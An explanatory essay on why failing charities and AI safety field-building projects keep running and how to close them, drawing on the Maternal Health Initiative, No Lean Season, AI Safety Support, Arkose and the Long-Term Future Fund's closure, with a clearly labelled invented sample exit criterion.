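# Closing failing AI safety and field-building organizations, and explaining the closure in public

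## Why weak charities and projects keep running

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Field-building is the part of that effort that brings people in and supports them through courses, career advice, fellowships and shared services. For example, BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety, and MATS pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors. According to 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety*, the number of people working full time on reducing AI risk grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, and much of the growth came from projects like these. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and counts itself as a field-builder, so it has some stake in crediting them. A project with no legal entity can take donations through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives the money and handles the administration.

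Philanthropists pay for most AI safety and field-building work. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave about $409 million to AI safety and related catastrophic risks in 2025, and the next largest, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million, according to estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Coefficient's field-building team alone gave over $150 million that year, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* by Asya Bergal, who works on the team. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made much smaller grants to AI safety projects, typically $10,000 to $150,000, until its managers closed it in August 2026. Every funder has a funding bar, the minimum expected value it requires to make a grant.

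Many of these funders and projects have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and explicit estimates to try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Another branch of the movement founds charities, including through Ambitious Impact (AIM), which runs the Charity Entrepreneurship programme. The programme's researchers look for promising interventions that few organizations carry out. Would-be founders try out ideas and partners, then pitch to a network of donors. Most of what follows about closing charities comes from people in or near that programme, and draws on global health more than AI.

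### The norm

Some people in effective altruism and AI safety think founders should plan for the possibility of stopping. On this view, before the results come in, founders should set an exit criterion, a result that will lead them to stop the project or change course. If the evidence is disappointing, they should act on it even if they could raise the money to carry on. If the project closes, they should publish a shutdown writeup explaining why it closed and what its leaders learned.

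A related tool is the reevaluation point, a date set in advance for asking whether the project's assumptions still hold. Sarah Eustis-Guthrie, who co-founded and then closed the Maternal Health Initiative, a family-planning charity in Ghana, strongly advocates setting them. In the interview *Sarah Eustis-Guthrie on why she shut down her charity* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), she argued that a fixed date ensures that founders ask the question and lets them put their doubts aside on other days.

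The second part of the norm is the demanding one because it applies even to projects that do some good. It compares a project with the counterfactual use of its resources, meaning what the same money and people would achieve elsewhere. Eustis-Guthrie's donors could have funded her friends' charities instead, so a programme that helped a little could still do less good than the alternative. She described AIM's approach as a set of bets in which it starts many charities, quickly expands the excellent ones and quickly closes the failures. People disagree about what to do with charities that fall between the two.

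An organization that gets bad news about its programme can pivot to a different one instead of closing. Eustis-Guthrie's example is New Incentives, which began by offering cash transfers in Nigeria to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their children. The founders judged that they could not expand that programme much, so they switched to paying families to immunize children and tested the new programme in a randomized trial. Eustis-Guthrie estimates that New Incentives now employs more than 3,000 people.

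Many closures have little to do with evidence about results. AI Safety Support and Arkose, two field-building organizations, closed mainly because they ran out of money. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing LTFF manager cites two reasons for closing, which are legal friction over unusual grants and other work that seemed more valuable. None of these public explanations is evidence that anyone applied an exit criterion.

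### Who pays and who receives

Rodriguez suggested to Eustis-Guthrie that charities seem to close much less often than businesses. Neither offered figures, but Eustis-Guthrie's explanation is about incentives and doesn't depend on the exact rates.

If a business sells a poor product, its customers stop buying, and unless it has a monopoly or something similar, it closes. In a charity, donors pay for a service that beneficiaries receive. Beneficiaries who get nothing useful have no payment to withhold. Donors can stop paying, but they don't use the service, so they judge it by the evidence they ask for, which might be a rigorous study or photographs of smiling people. The programme can therefore continue for as long as donors are satisfied, and their satisfaction reflects beneficiaries' welfare only as well as that evidence does. This can happen even when charity founders mean well, as Eustis-Guthrie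 thinks nearly all do.

Eustis-Guthrie's worst case is PlayPumps, a charity that installed playground equipment designed to pump water as children played. Donors loved the idea, and Laura Bush announced a $16 million contribution from USAID, the American aid agency. By Eustis-Guthrie's account, the charity had built hundreds of the pumps, perhaps over a thousand, before reports on whether they worked began to circulate seriously. PlayPumps cost about four times as much as hand pumps, were harder to repair, and had replaced hand pumps in some places. Every donor had reason to be pleased, but some communities probably ended up with less water than before.

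USAID is known for heavy reporting requirements, so the case counts against the idea that more paperwork would solve the problem. Supporters of trust-based philanthropy want to even out the power between donors and charities, which in practice mostly means asking charities for fewer reports. Eustis-Guthrie agrees with much of this. Another charity told her that it had hired someone part-time for a full year just to handle the reporting on one grant. The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has given away more than $17 billion in about four years, with no conditions as far as Eustis-Guthrie knows, which saves charities a lot of time.

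She objects, however, that trust-based philanthropy treats the charity as though it could speak for its beneficiaries. A charity can be honest and well run but still wrong about whether its programme helps. Lighter reporting frees up staff, but it doesn't show that anyone outside the charity benefits. She suggests that donors who want to hand power to beneficiaries give them cash to spend as they like. For everything else, she wants donors to ask fewer questions about budgets and pay for checks on whether the programme works. Few donors now pay for such checks, and she thinks this is one reason charities skip them. After she gave a talk on reevaluation points, someone from a very large charity told her that they never do anything of the kind.

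She also said that many effective altruist donors already behave much like trust-based ones. That matters for field-building, where a few such donors supply most of the money.

### Why the people inside carry on

A satisfied donor lets a weak programme continue, but founders usually see the weakness before the donor does and could stop on their own. Several things hold them back.

One reason weak projects keep running is sunk costs. The money and years already spent are gone whatever the founders decide, so they shouldn't affect the decision, but people find them very hard to ignore. Growth makes this worse. A commenter on *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, a pseudonymous post about the risk of founders quitting too early, pointed out that three years in, with funding still rising, it becomes socially difficult to admit that the project isn't achieving much.

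Founders also identify with their projects. Eustis-Guthrie felt that her charity's results were a judgment of her, though she doesn't fully endorse that feeling, and she would wake at night thinking about the organization. The board has the authority to close a charity and should counter the founder's attachment to it. But Vu Le (2022) observes in *Zombie Missions* that a founder's board members are often loyal friends who won't be honest about whether the charity should close. He adds that nonprofit workers tend to see any ending as a failure, and that there is very little help for closing a nonprofit compared with starting one. He recommends that nonprofits reconsider at least every five years whether they should still exist.

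Jobs are another reason weak charities keep running. The Maternal Health Initiative had three employees, and Rodriguez doubted that a charity with thirty could close as easily. Eustis-Guthrie, who was still looking for work four months after ending her own job, agreed. She thinks pivots are easier to ask for than closures, and that hiring generalists helps. Someone hired for five years' experience in nutrition has good reason not to openly question whether nutrition is the best use of the money.

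The best available evidence on how often organizations close is anecdotal. Another commenter on the cancellations post works in Gulu, in northern Uganda, where hundreds of organizations operate, and could not think of any that had closed in ten years because their leaders thought they weren't doing enough good. In this commenter's experience, charities close when the money runs out or when the person driving them leaves. A consultant who had worked with more than fifty mission-driven teams wrote in the same discussion that they had recommended closing an organization or a programme about a dozen times, and that only one client took the recommendation seriously.

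Neither person counted systematically. The Gulu commenter can only know the reasons that reached outsiders, and a charity whose leaders lost faith in it might well say that funding had ended. The consultant's clients may have hired a consultant because they wanted to keep going. Still, both accounts fit the incentives, and only a large number of unreported closures would overturn them.

### Why closure comes late

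Management research has a model that helps to explain the timing. William Weitzel and Ellen Jonsson set it out in "Decline in Organizations: A Literature Integration and Extension", in the *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 1989. *Lessons from Business*, an essay on what people winding up projects can learn from companies, summarizes its five stages:

1. Blindness: nobody recognizes the warning signs.
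2. Inaction: people see the signs and change nothing.
3. Faulty action: they try the wrong remedies.
4. Crisis: resources run down and options disappear.
5. Dissolution.

Closure starts to feel urgent around the fourth stage, when the organization has long been in decline. Leaders who act at the second stage can still pivot, return unspent money, or give staff proper notice, but by the fourth they mostly can't. Exit criteria are meant to force the decision early by defining the warning signs before anyone has a reason to explain them away.

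The model needs adjusting to fit charities. Weitzel and Jonsson define decline as an organization's failure to deal with pressures that threaten its long-term survival, at least in the adapted wording published by Hotel Intel, a hotel trade site. A useless product threatens a business's survival but not that of a charity with a contented donor, so the charity could do no good for decades without entering the first stage. When a crisis does come, it is financial, and it may affect good and bad charities alike. Any model like this also involves some hindsight, because warning signs are much easier to identify once the organization has gone.

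### Why field-building is hard to judge

A field-builder who looks honestly at the evidence may still be unable to tell whether the project works. The Maternal Health Initiative could survey women about whether they were using contraception, but a field-builder has to wait for a course to lead to a career, the career to useful research or policy, and that work to a lower chance of catastrophe. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says its most important results, such as new organizations and influential research, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear after the programme ends. Even then, nobody can directly observe the reduction in catastrophic risk.

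The gap between donor and beneficiary is wider here too. Participants take the course, but the intended beneficiaries are all the people an AI catastrophe would harm, and they can't tell donors whether the course helped. Participants may be delighted with a fellowship that does nothing for AI safety.

Projects therefore rely on proxy measures, which are easier to measure than the outcome that matters. They usually use the share of past participants who now work in AI safety, and participants' own reports of how much difference the programme made. 80,000 Hours lists fast, concrete feedback from surveys as an attraction of field-building, but the same guide also describes field-building as work "whose impact you may never fully see". Both are true because the surveys measure proxies for that impact.

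Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked what 17 such programmes had published about their results. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Where programmes discussed what would have happened without them, they had asked the participants. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had named its outcome measures before a cohort began, which is a particular problem for the norm, since an exit criterion needs a measure fixed in advance. (Some may have private ones.)

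How much credit a course deserves depends heavily on how many of its participants would have entered the field anyway. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people reached by BlueDot now have full-time AI safety jobs, and reasons that if the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers. If the true figure is 1%, the credit falls to about 10. No published comparison shows which is closer. Thomas-Walters points out that even a participant who needed the course to get the job adds little if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

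Asking participants can't settle whether a programme made a difference. Kidd reports that 78% of respondents to a MATS survey thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen are the most likely to have entered the field without the programme. Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of people doing or likely to do high-impact work has a similar weakness. In that survey, 60% of respondents listed a project funded by Coefficient's field-building team among their four main career influences. As Bergal acknowledges, some respondents came through field-building organizations, and because Coefficient ran the survey, they may have had its grantees in mind.

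Outside evaluators also find it hard to tell whether participants needed a programme. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that the camp, a part-time research programme, spends roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. But Arb warned that the camp draws on people already interested in AI safety, some of whom may not have needed it.

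To get better evidence, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed, using scores the programmes already have. Most cohorts are too small to give a useful result on their own (LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people), so programmes would have to pool their data. Whether this comparison would capture a programme's main effect is still disputed. Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, objected that a programme exists mainly for its three best participants, whom a comparison at the cutoff would miss. Thomas-Walters answered a similar worry from another commenter by saying that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have found an AI safety job without the programme.

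Some evaluations exist, but only donors see them. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. ML4Good wrote an impact assessment for a funding application and published it only after Thomas-Walters's audit appeared.

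## Deciding to stop: exit criteria and the Maternal Health Initiative

The Maternal Health Initiative (MHI) came out of AIM's 2022 programme. Its founders, Sarah Eustis-Guthrie and Ben Williamson, wanted nurses in Ghana to offer contraceptive counselling at routine appointments after a birth. A pregnancy soon after a birth is riskier for mother and child, but few women use contraception in those months. Nearly all new mothers visit a clinic, if only to have the baby vaccinated. The founders hoped to gain a year of healthy life for every $70 they spent, which would have put MHI among the best charities in global health.

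The founders decided to close MHI in January 2024, about eighteen months after they started. MHI still had money, which they chose to redirect to other organizations, so a lack of funds doesn't explain the decision.

### Doubts before the pilot

The doubts began within weeks. On a visit to Accra in September 2022, the founders saw billboards for family planning and worried that women there already had good access to it. The north, where they later worked, turned out to be very different. They also disliked how AIM's cost-effectiveness model converted new contraceptive users into pregnancies averted, which was the most important step in the estimate. Then Eustis-Guthrie read that couples in sub-Saharan Africa abstain from sex for an average of nine months after a birth, and contraception has no benefit for a woman while she is abstaining. The experts she asked weren't worried. As a newcomer,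 she thought she was more likely than they were to be making a silly mistake, so she set the question aside.

That autumn the founders discussed whether to continue. Eustis-Guthrie told Rodriguez and Harris that the founders decided only running a programme in the field could resolve their doubts, so they agreed to run one and revisit the question in a year.

### What the pilot found

MHI held its first training session, for about 25 nurses and midwives, in April 2023. A month later, the trainees knew a lot about contraception but weren't counselling women consistently. The founders therefore wrote two structured models for nurses to follow, tested them, and ran a formal pilot at six hospitals from September to December 2023.

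In the first model, a nurse spent about 20 minutes on contraception with each woman at her postnatal check-ups in the first six weeks after birth. In the second, at the monthly child immunization clinics that follow, a nurse gave a group talk to the waiting mothers, then spoke briefly to each one as her child got its injection and offered her a referral card. The founders hoped contraceptive use would rise by about 10 percentage points.

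Surveyors interviewed 205 women before the training and 226 different women six weeks after it. They also phoned women two weeks after the interview, because local advisers pointed out that many would want to consult their husbands before deciding. The table gives the share of women before and after the training, with the number of women in brackets.

| | Postnatal check-ups | Immunization clinics |
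| --- | --- | --- |
| Received one-to-one counselling | 18% (100) to 40% (106) | 28% (105) to 56% (120) |
| Using modern contraception, asked at the clinic | 2% (100) to 5% (106) | 15% (105) to 14% (120) |
| Using modern contraception, asked by phone | 0% (50) to 22% (41) | 15% (52) to 14% (59) |

At the immunization clinics, counselling doubled but contraceptive use stayed about the same. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in use, calculated from the published counts, runs from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 8. The hoped-for gain is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is plausible. The true interval is probably wider, because women at the same hospital tend to be similar and the pilot covered only a few hospitals.

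The postnatal results conflict, with the clinic answers well short of the target and the phone answers double it. But the 22% from the phone survey is only nine of the 41 women reached, out of 106 in the later group. If none of the others had taken up contraception, the true figure would be about 8%, just under the target. Eustis-Guthrie also worried that women who answer the phone differ from those who don't. Only one of the three hospitals in this arm delivered the counselling reliably. Contraceptive use there rose by more than 10 points, but the founders hadn't surveyed enough women to trust a result from a single hospital.

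The design also had no comparison group, so nobody could separate the effect of the training from anything else that changed that autumn. The survey answers were suspect too. At one immunization session, the founders saw that nurses weren't using MHI's materials, yet both the nurses and the mothers reported in surveys that the nurses had used them.

### Why the founders stopped trusting the target

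MHI concluded that the postnatal model might have come close to the 10-point target or beaten it. But Eustis-Guthrie and Williamson went back to the doubts they had set aside and decided that even a real 10-point rise wouldn't be good enough. Founders who wanted to carry on could have pointed to the one good hospital and asked for money to repeat its results.

The founders wanted fewer unintended pregnancies, particularly ones soon after a birth, and contraceptive use was a proxy for this. Most studies of family planning count contraceptive users because measuring pregnancies takes a long time and a lot of women. The founders searched for studies of similar clinic-based programmes that had counted pregnancies and found three. Two reported no effect, and the third reported a 0.7% fall in closely spaced pregnancies. One of the papers gave its pregnancy result in a single line and didn't discuss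 it.

The likely explanation was sexual abstinence after birth, which had bothered Eustis-Guthrie in 2022, together with breastfeeding. In MHI's own surveys, at least 96% of the women at postnatal check-ups were abstaining from sex, as were 68% to 82% of those at immunization clinics. Almost all were breastfeeding, which can delay the return of a woman's periods for months. The World Health Organization counts breastfeeding as contraception only under strict conditions, such as giving the baby no other food or water. But Eustis-Guthrie found studies in which women who didn't meet those conditions were still about 94% protected from pregnancy if their periods hadn't returned. In household surveys from 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, natural protection after a birth lasted more than 14 months on average. The postnatal programme could therefore have doubled its target and still prevented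 almost no pregnancies in the weeks when it was signing women up.

This argument has gaps. Protection lasts 14 months on average, but many women lose it much earlier, and closely spaced pregnancies do happen. Some experts don't believe what women tell surveyors about abstinence. A woman who starts contraception early may still be using it when she needs it, although MHI was concerned about how many women stop. Three studies aren't many, and Eustis-Guthrie knows of a couple of programmes with repeated home visits that did reduce closely spaced pregnancies. She remains unsure how good or bad clinic-based counselling is.

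Eustis-Guthrie is sure that the counselling isn't among the most cost-effective programmes. That was enough reason to close MHI, because the founders judged it by what else its money could do. Someone who asked only whether the counselling did some good could read the same evidence and keep going. Many funders continue to support such work. Eustis-Guthrie guesses that tens of millions of dollars a year go to family planning after birth, and the people she has approached about her findings have mostly been sceptical.

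Much of the evidence that led MHI to close had been published before the pilot began, so the founders had been wrong to think that only a programme on the ground could resolve their doubts. The figures on abstinence were available in 2022, and at least one of the three pregnancy studies dates from 2021. The pilot did help, because nurses kept messaging Eustis-Guthrie that breastfeeding women felt already protected from pregnancy, which made her check whether the women were right.

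### Closing instead of pivoting

Before Christmas, the founders provisionally decided to close. They then took a break to see whether they still agreed with the decision, and confirmed it at the end of January.

The founders had considered pivoting to other health work in Ghana or to another kind of family planning, since MHI had contacts in Ghana's hospitals and some knowledge of family planning. They had chosen Ghana partly because its health system seemed strong enough to take over the programme one day, but they thought money for most other health work would go further in a country with more disease. Other kinds of family planning, such as mass-media campaigns and keeping clinics supplied, looked promising, but capable organizations were already working on them. One founder no longer wanted to work on family planning, and neither wanted to run a pivoted MHI alone.

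That last reason is personal, and a different pair of founders with the same data might have pivoted. Eustis-Guthrie said she found it miserable to run a programme she had stopped believing in, and that closing was in some ways the best choice for the founders' own wellbeing. Founders are usually under pressure to continue, but these two also had a reason to want to stop.

Their shutdown writeup, which readers received warmly, includes a list of mistakes. They tested two models when they could have tested one properly. They spent too much time on communications, internal processes and funders. They were so conscious of their inexperience that they asked too little of the government and their partners. They also argued for weeks over questions that fieldwork could have answered, when $5,000 of extra monitoring would have paid for itself by saving the team two weeks. In the interview, Eustis-Guthrie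 added that they had worked at 18 facilities and that she wished they had stayed at one.

### A procedure for doubts

For more than a year, Eustis-Guthrie worried about abstinence during meetings on other subjects or tried not to think about it. The procedure she now recommends is mostly what she wishes she had done.

Founders should keep a running list of concerns from the first day. When something worrying happens, they add it to the list and return to work. At fixed reevaluation points, perhaps once a quarter, they put the concerns in a table that records how sure they are of each one and how much it would change their overall assessment of the programme, then ask other people for their views. Finally, they decide whether the combined uncertainty is more than they can accept, given what else they could be doing.

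The table would have helped MHI because it sorts doubts by their consequences. The bad feeling in Accra was vague and had little bearing on a programme in the north. But by Eustis-Guthrie's rough reasoning, if half the new contraceptive users were abstaining, the programme would prevent half as many pregnancies as the model predicted. Because the possible effect was so large, MHI should have searched thoroughly for studies on abstinence in 2022, whatever the experts thought.

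The last step is still a judgment, and tired or attached founders can judge badly. An exit criterion is supposed to limit their discretion. MHI's 10-point target wasn't quite an exit criterion, because the founders hadn't said what they would do if they missed it. Eustis-Guthrie recalls thinking that a result somewhat below 10 would leave room to improve the programme. If they had committed to continuing any model that reached 10 points, the phone survey might have led them to keep the postnatal model. A criterion makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but it doesn't protect against a good result on the wrong measure. MHI's founders caught that problem because they had also promised themselves to revisit the old questions.

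### A pivot and a cancelled programme

New Incentives, the Nigerian cash-transfer charity, switched from preventing HIV transmission to vaccinating children more gradually than Eustis-Guthrie's short account suggests. It first widened its HIV programme to include other pregnant women who gave birth in a clinic, according to Giving What We Can, which promotes effective giving. It moved to vaccination in 2017. The vaccination programme was its third version, according to *New Incentives*, a grant page by GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective.

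Its funder made the change easier. A grant record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *New Incentives* divides $368,587 into $205,024 to close the old programme and $163,563 to pilot the new one. The founders could admit that a programme had reached its limit and still keep their staff. They also kept doing what they were good at, paying people in Nigeria to use clinics, but changed what they paid for. MHI had no comparable skill to carry over.

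The pivot worked. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) estimated that the programme grew from about 70,000 children in 2020 to about 1.5 million in 2023, and judged it twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had first estimated. By May 2026 it had enrolled 6.8 million infants, according to *AMA* (2026) by Janumpalli, the charity's founder. The case is famous because it went so well, which makes it weak evidence of how pivots usually turn out.

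Evidence Action, a larger charity that tests programmes and expands the best of them, took a different approach with No Lean Season, which lent poor labourers in northern Bangladesh about $20 to travel for work in the hungry months before harvest. In the first trial, small loans and grants raised the share of households that sent someone away to work from 36% to 58%, according to VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017). GiveWell made No Lean Season one of its top charities in November 2017.

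That season, Evidence Action offered loans to 158,155 households, almost ten times as many as the year before, and researchers ran a randomized trial alongside. They found no effect on migration and no significant effect on income. According to its *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*, GiveWell had expected the programme to achieve 80% of the extra migration seen in the best earlier result. It lowered that to 40%, which halved its estimate of cost-effectiveness, and took the programme off its list of top charities with Evidence Action's agreement. Evidence Action stopped raising money for No Lean Season but didn't end it. Its staff suspected that the problem was how the programme had been delivered, so they redesigned it and began a second large trial.

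Evidence Action cancelled the programme in 2019 without waiting for the next results. In February, it had heard allegations that its local partner had tried to bribe officials for a permit. It ended the partnership, although investigators couldn't confirm that anyone had paid a bribe. In *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, the charity estimated that it might need one to two years to get back to where it had been, and judged that its other programmes were a better use of the time. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* reports that the loss of the partner was the deciding factor. After the disappointing trial, the programme wasn't worth rescuing, but without the allegations it would probably have run until the next results came in.

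Those results were better. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023), a draft paper co-written by one of the programme's developers, found that the 2018 loan offer raised migration by 12 percentage points in the original districts and had no effect in the new ones. The early trials had shown increases of 25 to 40 points. The researchers attribute much of the shortfall to the proxy the lender used to judge its loan officers, which was the number of loans they made. The safest loans were to men who would have migrated anyway, and the researchers estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into reaching these men as into reaching those who would go only with a loan.

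When a field-building project counts how many of its participants get AI safety jobs, its staff face the same temptation, because the easiest people to place are those who were already likely to get such jobs.

Evidence Action kept operating after it lost a programme. It has also dropped a nutrition campaign in Kenya and a school lesson on HIV in Botswana after evaluations with unclear results. It could treat an unclear result as a reason to stop because its existence didn't depend on either programme. At a charity with only one programme, the same result puts everyone's job at risk.

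### A sample exit criterion

The following criterion is invented, and so is the project. Suppose that an organization gives one-to-one career advice to people who want to work on AI safety, and that it has 400 suitable applicants and time to advise 200. Before the first call, its founders write down:

- Measure: the share of applicants working at least half-time on AI safety a year after applications close, checked against public profiles or with employers. The project picks the 200 by lottery and traces all 400.
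- Threshold: the share among those it advised must be at least 5 percentage points higher than among the rest. If it can't trace 80% of each group, it has missed the threshold.
- Date: applications close on 31 March 2027. The count takes place on 31 March 2028, and the decision follows by 30 April.
- Decider: a panel of three people who are neither employees nor close friends of the founders. The founders present the results but don't vote.
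- Action: if the project misses the threshold, it takes no new clients from 1 May 2028, gives staff three months' pay, offers its unspent money back to funders and publishes the figures. If it meets the threshold, it may raise money for two more years.

The lottery deals with the loan officers' problem, because people who would have found a job anyway should be equally common in both groups. The tracing rule deals with MHI's problem with unanswered phone calls.

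The panel could still reach the wrong conclusion by chance. Suppose 10% of applicants would find this work without advice, and the advice is worth its cost if it raises that share to 20%. A project that achieved this would have about an 8% chance of missing the threshold, and a useless one would have about a 5% chance of passing. Detecting an effect half that size with the same error rates would take about four times as many applicants. Most field-building projects are too small for that and, on their own, would have to accept higher error rates.

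A job is also only a proxy for a lower risk of catastrophe, so the project needs a reevaluation point as well. In October 2027 the panel could read the list of concerns and ask, for instance, whether employers would otherwise have hired someone just as good. The founders could agree that this review may close a project that is on course to meet the criterion but may not save one that fails it, so that they can't use the review to escape the criterion. That rule would sometimes close a good project because its founders had picked a poor measure, and they would have to accept that before they started.

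## AI safety closures and what their public explanations disclose

AI Safety Support and Arkose, the field-building organizations that ran out of money, published much less about their closures than MHI did. Outsiders know AI Safety Support's reasons for closing mainly because readers asked about them.

### AI Safety Support

AI Safety Support (AISS) helped people who wanted to work on AI safety but had few contacts in the field. It offered free health coaching, a newsletter, a Slack workspace and a page of links, and it acted as fiscal sponsor to other projects. According to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, AISS had received $25,000 from EA Funds, the LTFF's parent body, and $200,000 each from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund by July 2022. The Future Fund collapsed that November, along with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

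On 30 July 2023, AISS's founder, JJ Hepburn, announced an "indefinite pause" in a post of a few short paragraphs. Hepburn wrote that lack of funding was only part of the reason and that AISS wasn't looking for offers of money. Hepburn said a longer explanation might follow, but expected that waiting to write one would mean never announcing the closure.

Readers still asked for more explanation. One commenter blamed the closure entirely on money, adding that people who don't get paid tend to quit. Hepburn answered that the causes were burnout and lack of funds, and the replies that followed explain how the two were connected.

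AISS had applied to the LTFF and ran out of money while waiting for a decision. Hepburn had meanwhile talked to a private donor who could have funded AISS for a full year. The donor hesitated, assuming that the LTFF had plenty of money and was delaying because it had found some problem with AISS. A few days after announcing the pause, Hepburn learned that the LTFF hadn't decided because it was itself short of money. Hepburn concluded that the LTFF would already have rejected an application below its normal funding bar. If that's right, the donor had misread a delay that was mildly good news about AISS.

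The LTFF appealed publicly for money at the end of August, a month too late for AISS. According to EA Funds, the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million by 13 September, which Open Philanthropy's matching tripled, and a member of its team thought it was no longer very short of money for the next six months. Hepburn believes that knowing the LTFF's position earlier could have helped both organizations, because the donor would also have known about it. This is one applicant's account, but the quick response to the appeal makes it plausible.

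A grant would have kept AISS open only temporarily, because Hepburn had already decided not to run it after the grant ended. Hepburn later wrote that a core reason for closing was not wanting to be an applicant again. Money and burnout are hard to separate here because seeking funding was part of what wore the founder out.

Much of the organization survived. The Australian charity behind it, AI Safety Support Ltd, continued to sponsor other projects. Open Philanthropy recommended a $732,631 grant to it for the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, more than all the grants listed above for AISS. The Slack workspace stayed open while Hepburn looked for someone to take it over. Hepburn's next project, Ashgro, offers AI safety projects fiscal sponsorship through an American charity. Fiscal sponsors usually take a percentage of the money they handle, so this part of AISS's work could pay for itself,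 while the free coaching and advice for newcomers needed donors.

### Arkose

Arkose tried to interest experienced machine learning researchers in AI safety. Each week its staff emailed 200 to 500 people, such as researchers who had published at the leading conferences, and invited them to book a call. About 2.3% responded. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 people. The average call lasted 37 minutes, and 96% of those people had only one call.

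Most of Arkose's money came from a single $683,000 grant that the Survival and Flourishing Fund made in mid-2023. In May 2025, with that grant nearly spent, Arkose appealed for $200,000 to run for another year. It wrote that several funders had said it was close to their bar for funding. Small donors could pledge money that Arkose would collect only if the total was enough to keep it open, and one reader offered $8,000.

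The organization closed the next month. By then it had applied to all the major funders of AI safety field-building and several minor ones. It could have redesigned its programme to appeal to them, but it had little money left and almost no feedback to work from.

In its closing post, Arkose reported that 78% of the people it spoke to said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. It explained in a footnote that this is 78% of the 52% who filled in the feedback form, which is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call. The figure for the whole group could be from 41% to 89%, depending on how the others would have answered.

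People filled in the form immediately after the call. In a 2024 update, Arkose said it asked how much they thought the call would change their involvement, so the answers are forecasts. Of the 86 people who had answered by then, 53 expected to speed up their involvement by three months or less, 12 expected to speed it up by three to twelve months, and three reported a significant change of direction. When Arkose next published figures, 115 people had answered, and still three reported a significant change of direction.

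Arkose also sent a form six months after each call, which is a better test. By the time of an earlier funding pitch, only 12 people had returned it. Five of them had applied for jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. When a reader of the closing post asked about careers and publications, Arkose shared a chart of the six-month answers but withheld individual successes for privacy.

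Arkose had a better answer than most field-builders to the objection that its participants would have joined the field anyway. Its staff judged that 46% of the people they reached by cold email knew nothing about AI safety before the call. But such people are also less likely to change fields after a 37-minute conversation, and the survey can't show how many did.

Arkose projected a cost of about $1,000 per call for the following year, but its past calls probably cost closer to $2,000 each, if it spent most of the $683,000 on them and on its website and set-up. Arb estimated that AI Safety Camp cost $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. To match that at $2,000 per call, Arkose would have needed roughly 21 to 52 new researchers from its 311 calls, or fewer if senior people are worth more. The published figures don't show whether it achieved this.

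The funders' refusals don't settle the question either. Arkose guessed that they feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety. Its funding pitch had named three other ways the project could fail: Arkose might run out of suitable people to contact, the calls might be below the funding bar even if it ran them well, or the field might not need more researchers. There was some evidence for the first. The response rate had fallen from 2.9% to 1.7% after a change of director, and Arkose thought this was partly because it had emailed the most promising people first.

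Any of these could lead a funder to refuse, and so could a shortage of money, which held up AISS. If Arkose was close to the funding bar, the funders probably thought the calls did some good but preferred to fund something else. Closing Arkose would then be reasonable, but it wouldn't mean the project had failed. Several refusals are also weaker evidence than they seem if funders watch each other, as AISS's donor watched the LTFF.

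Unexplained refusals can mislead other founders too. Hepburn gives the example of a fund that rejects a project because a better version might come along. A founder planning a better version hears that the first project couldn't get money, concludes that funders don't want this kind of work, and gives up. Arkose did tell potential successors that it still liked the idea and invited them to get in touch. A copy of its website, with its reading list and database of researchers, is still online.

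### Closures in 2026

When the LTFF closed, it had about $3.7 million left. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. With applicants' consent, they also passed applications to another funding platform, and they promised to notify anyone whose application was moved. A commenter pointed out that in such a small field, much of the money would probably go to the managers' friends and former colleagues.

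The successor's promises would meet some of Hepburn's complaints. EA Funds says it will answer applicants quickly and reliably, and publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why. Hepburn had also wanted fixed application rounds, a decision date the fund could easily meet, and a published total of the money requested and granted in each round. From those totals, applicants could tell how much a shortage of money contributed to a rejection. The new fund accepts applications all year rather than in rounds.

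Coordinal Research, which was building software to automate AI safety research, published the year's most detailed first-hand account of a closure. Its founder had raised $125,000 from an investor and parted from two cofounders in about four months. During a last push in early 2026, the system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, roughly tripled in a month, but a friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it. By then the founder was burned out and decided to stop unless someone funded the work. In April, Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience.

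The founder also thinks that most tools of this kind will get built without outside organizations. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had already made some of Coordinal's work redundant. The founder suspects that small grants can do net harm, because they keep a project running without paying for enough work to find out whether it succeeds. A small grant made out of caution may only delay the closure.

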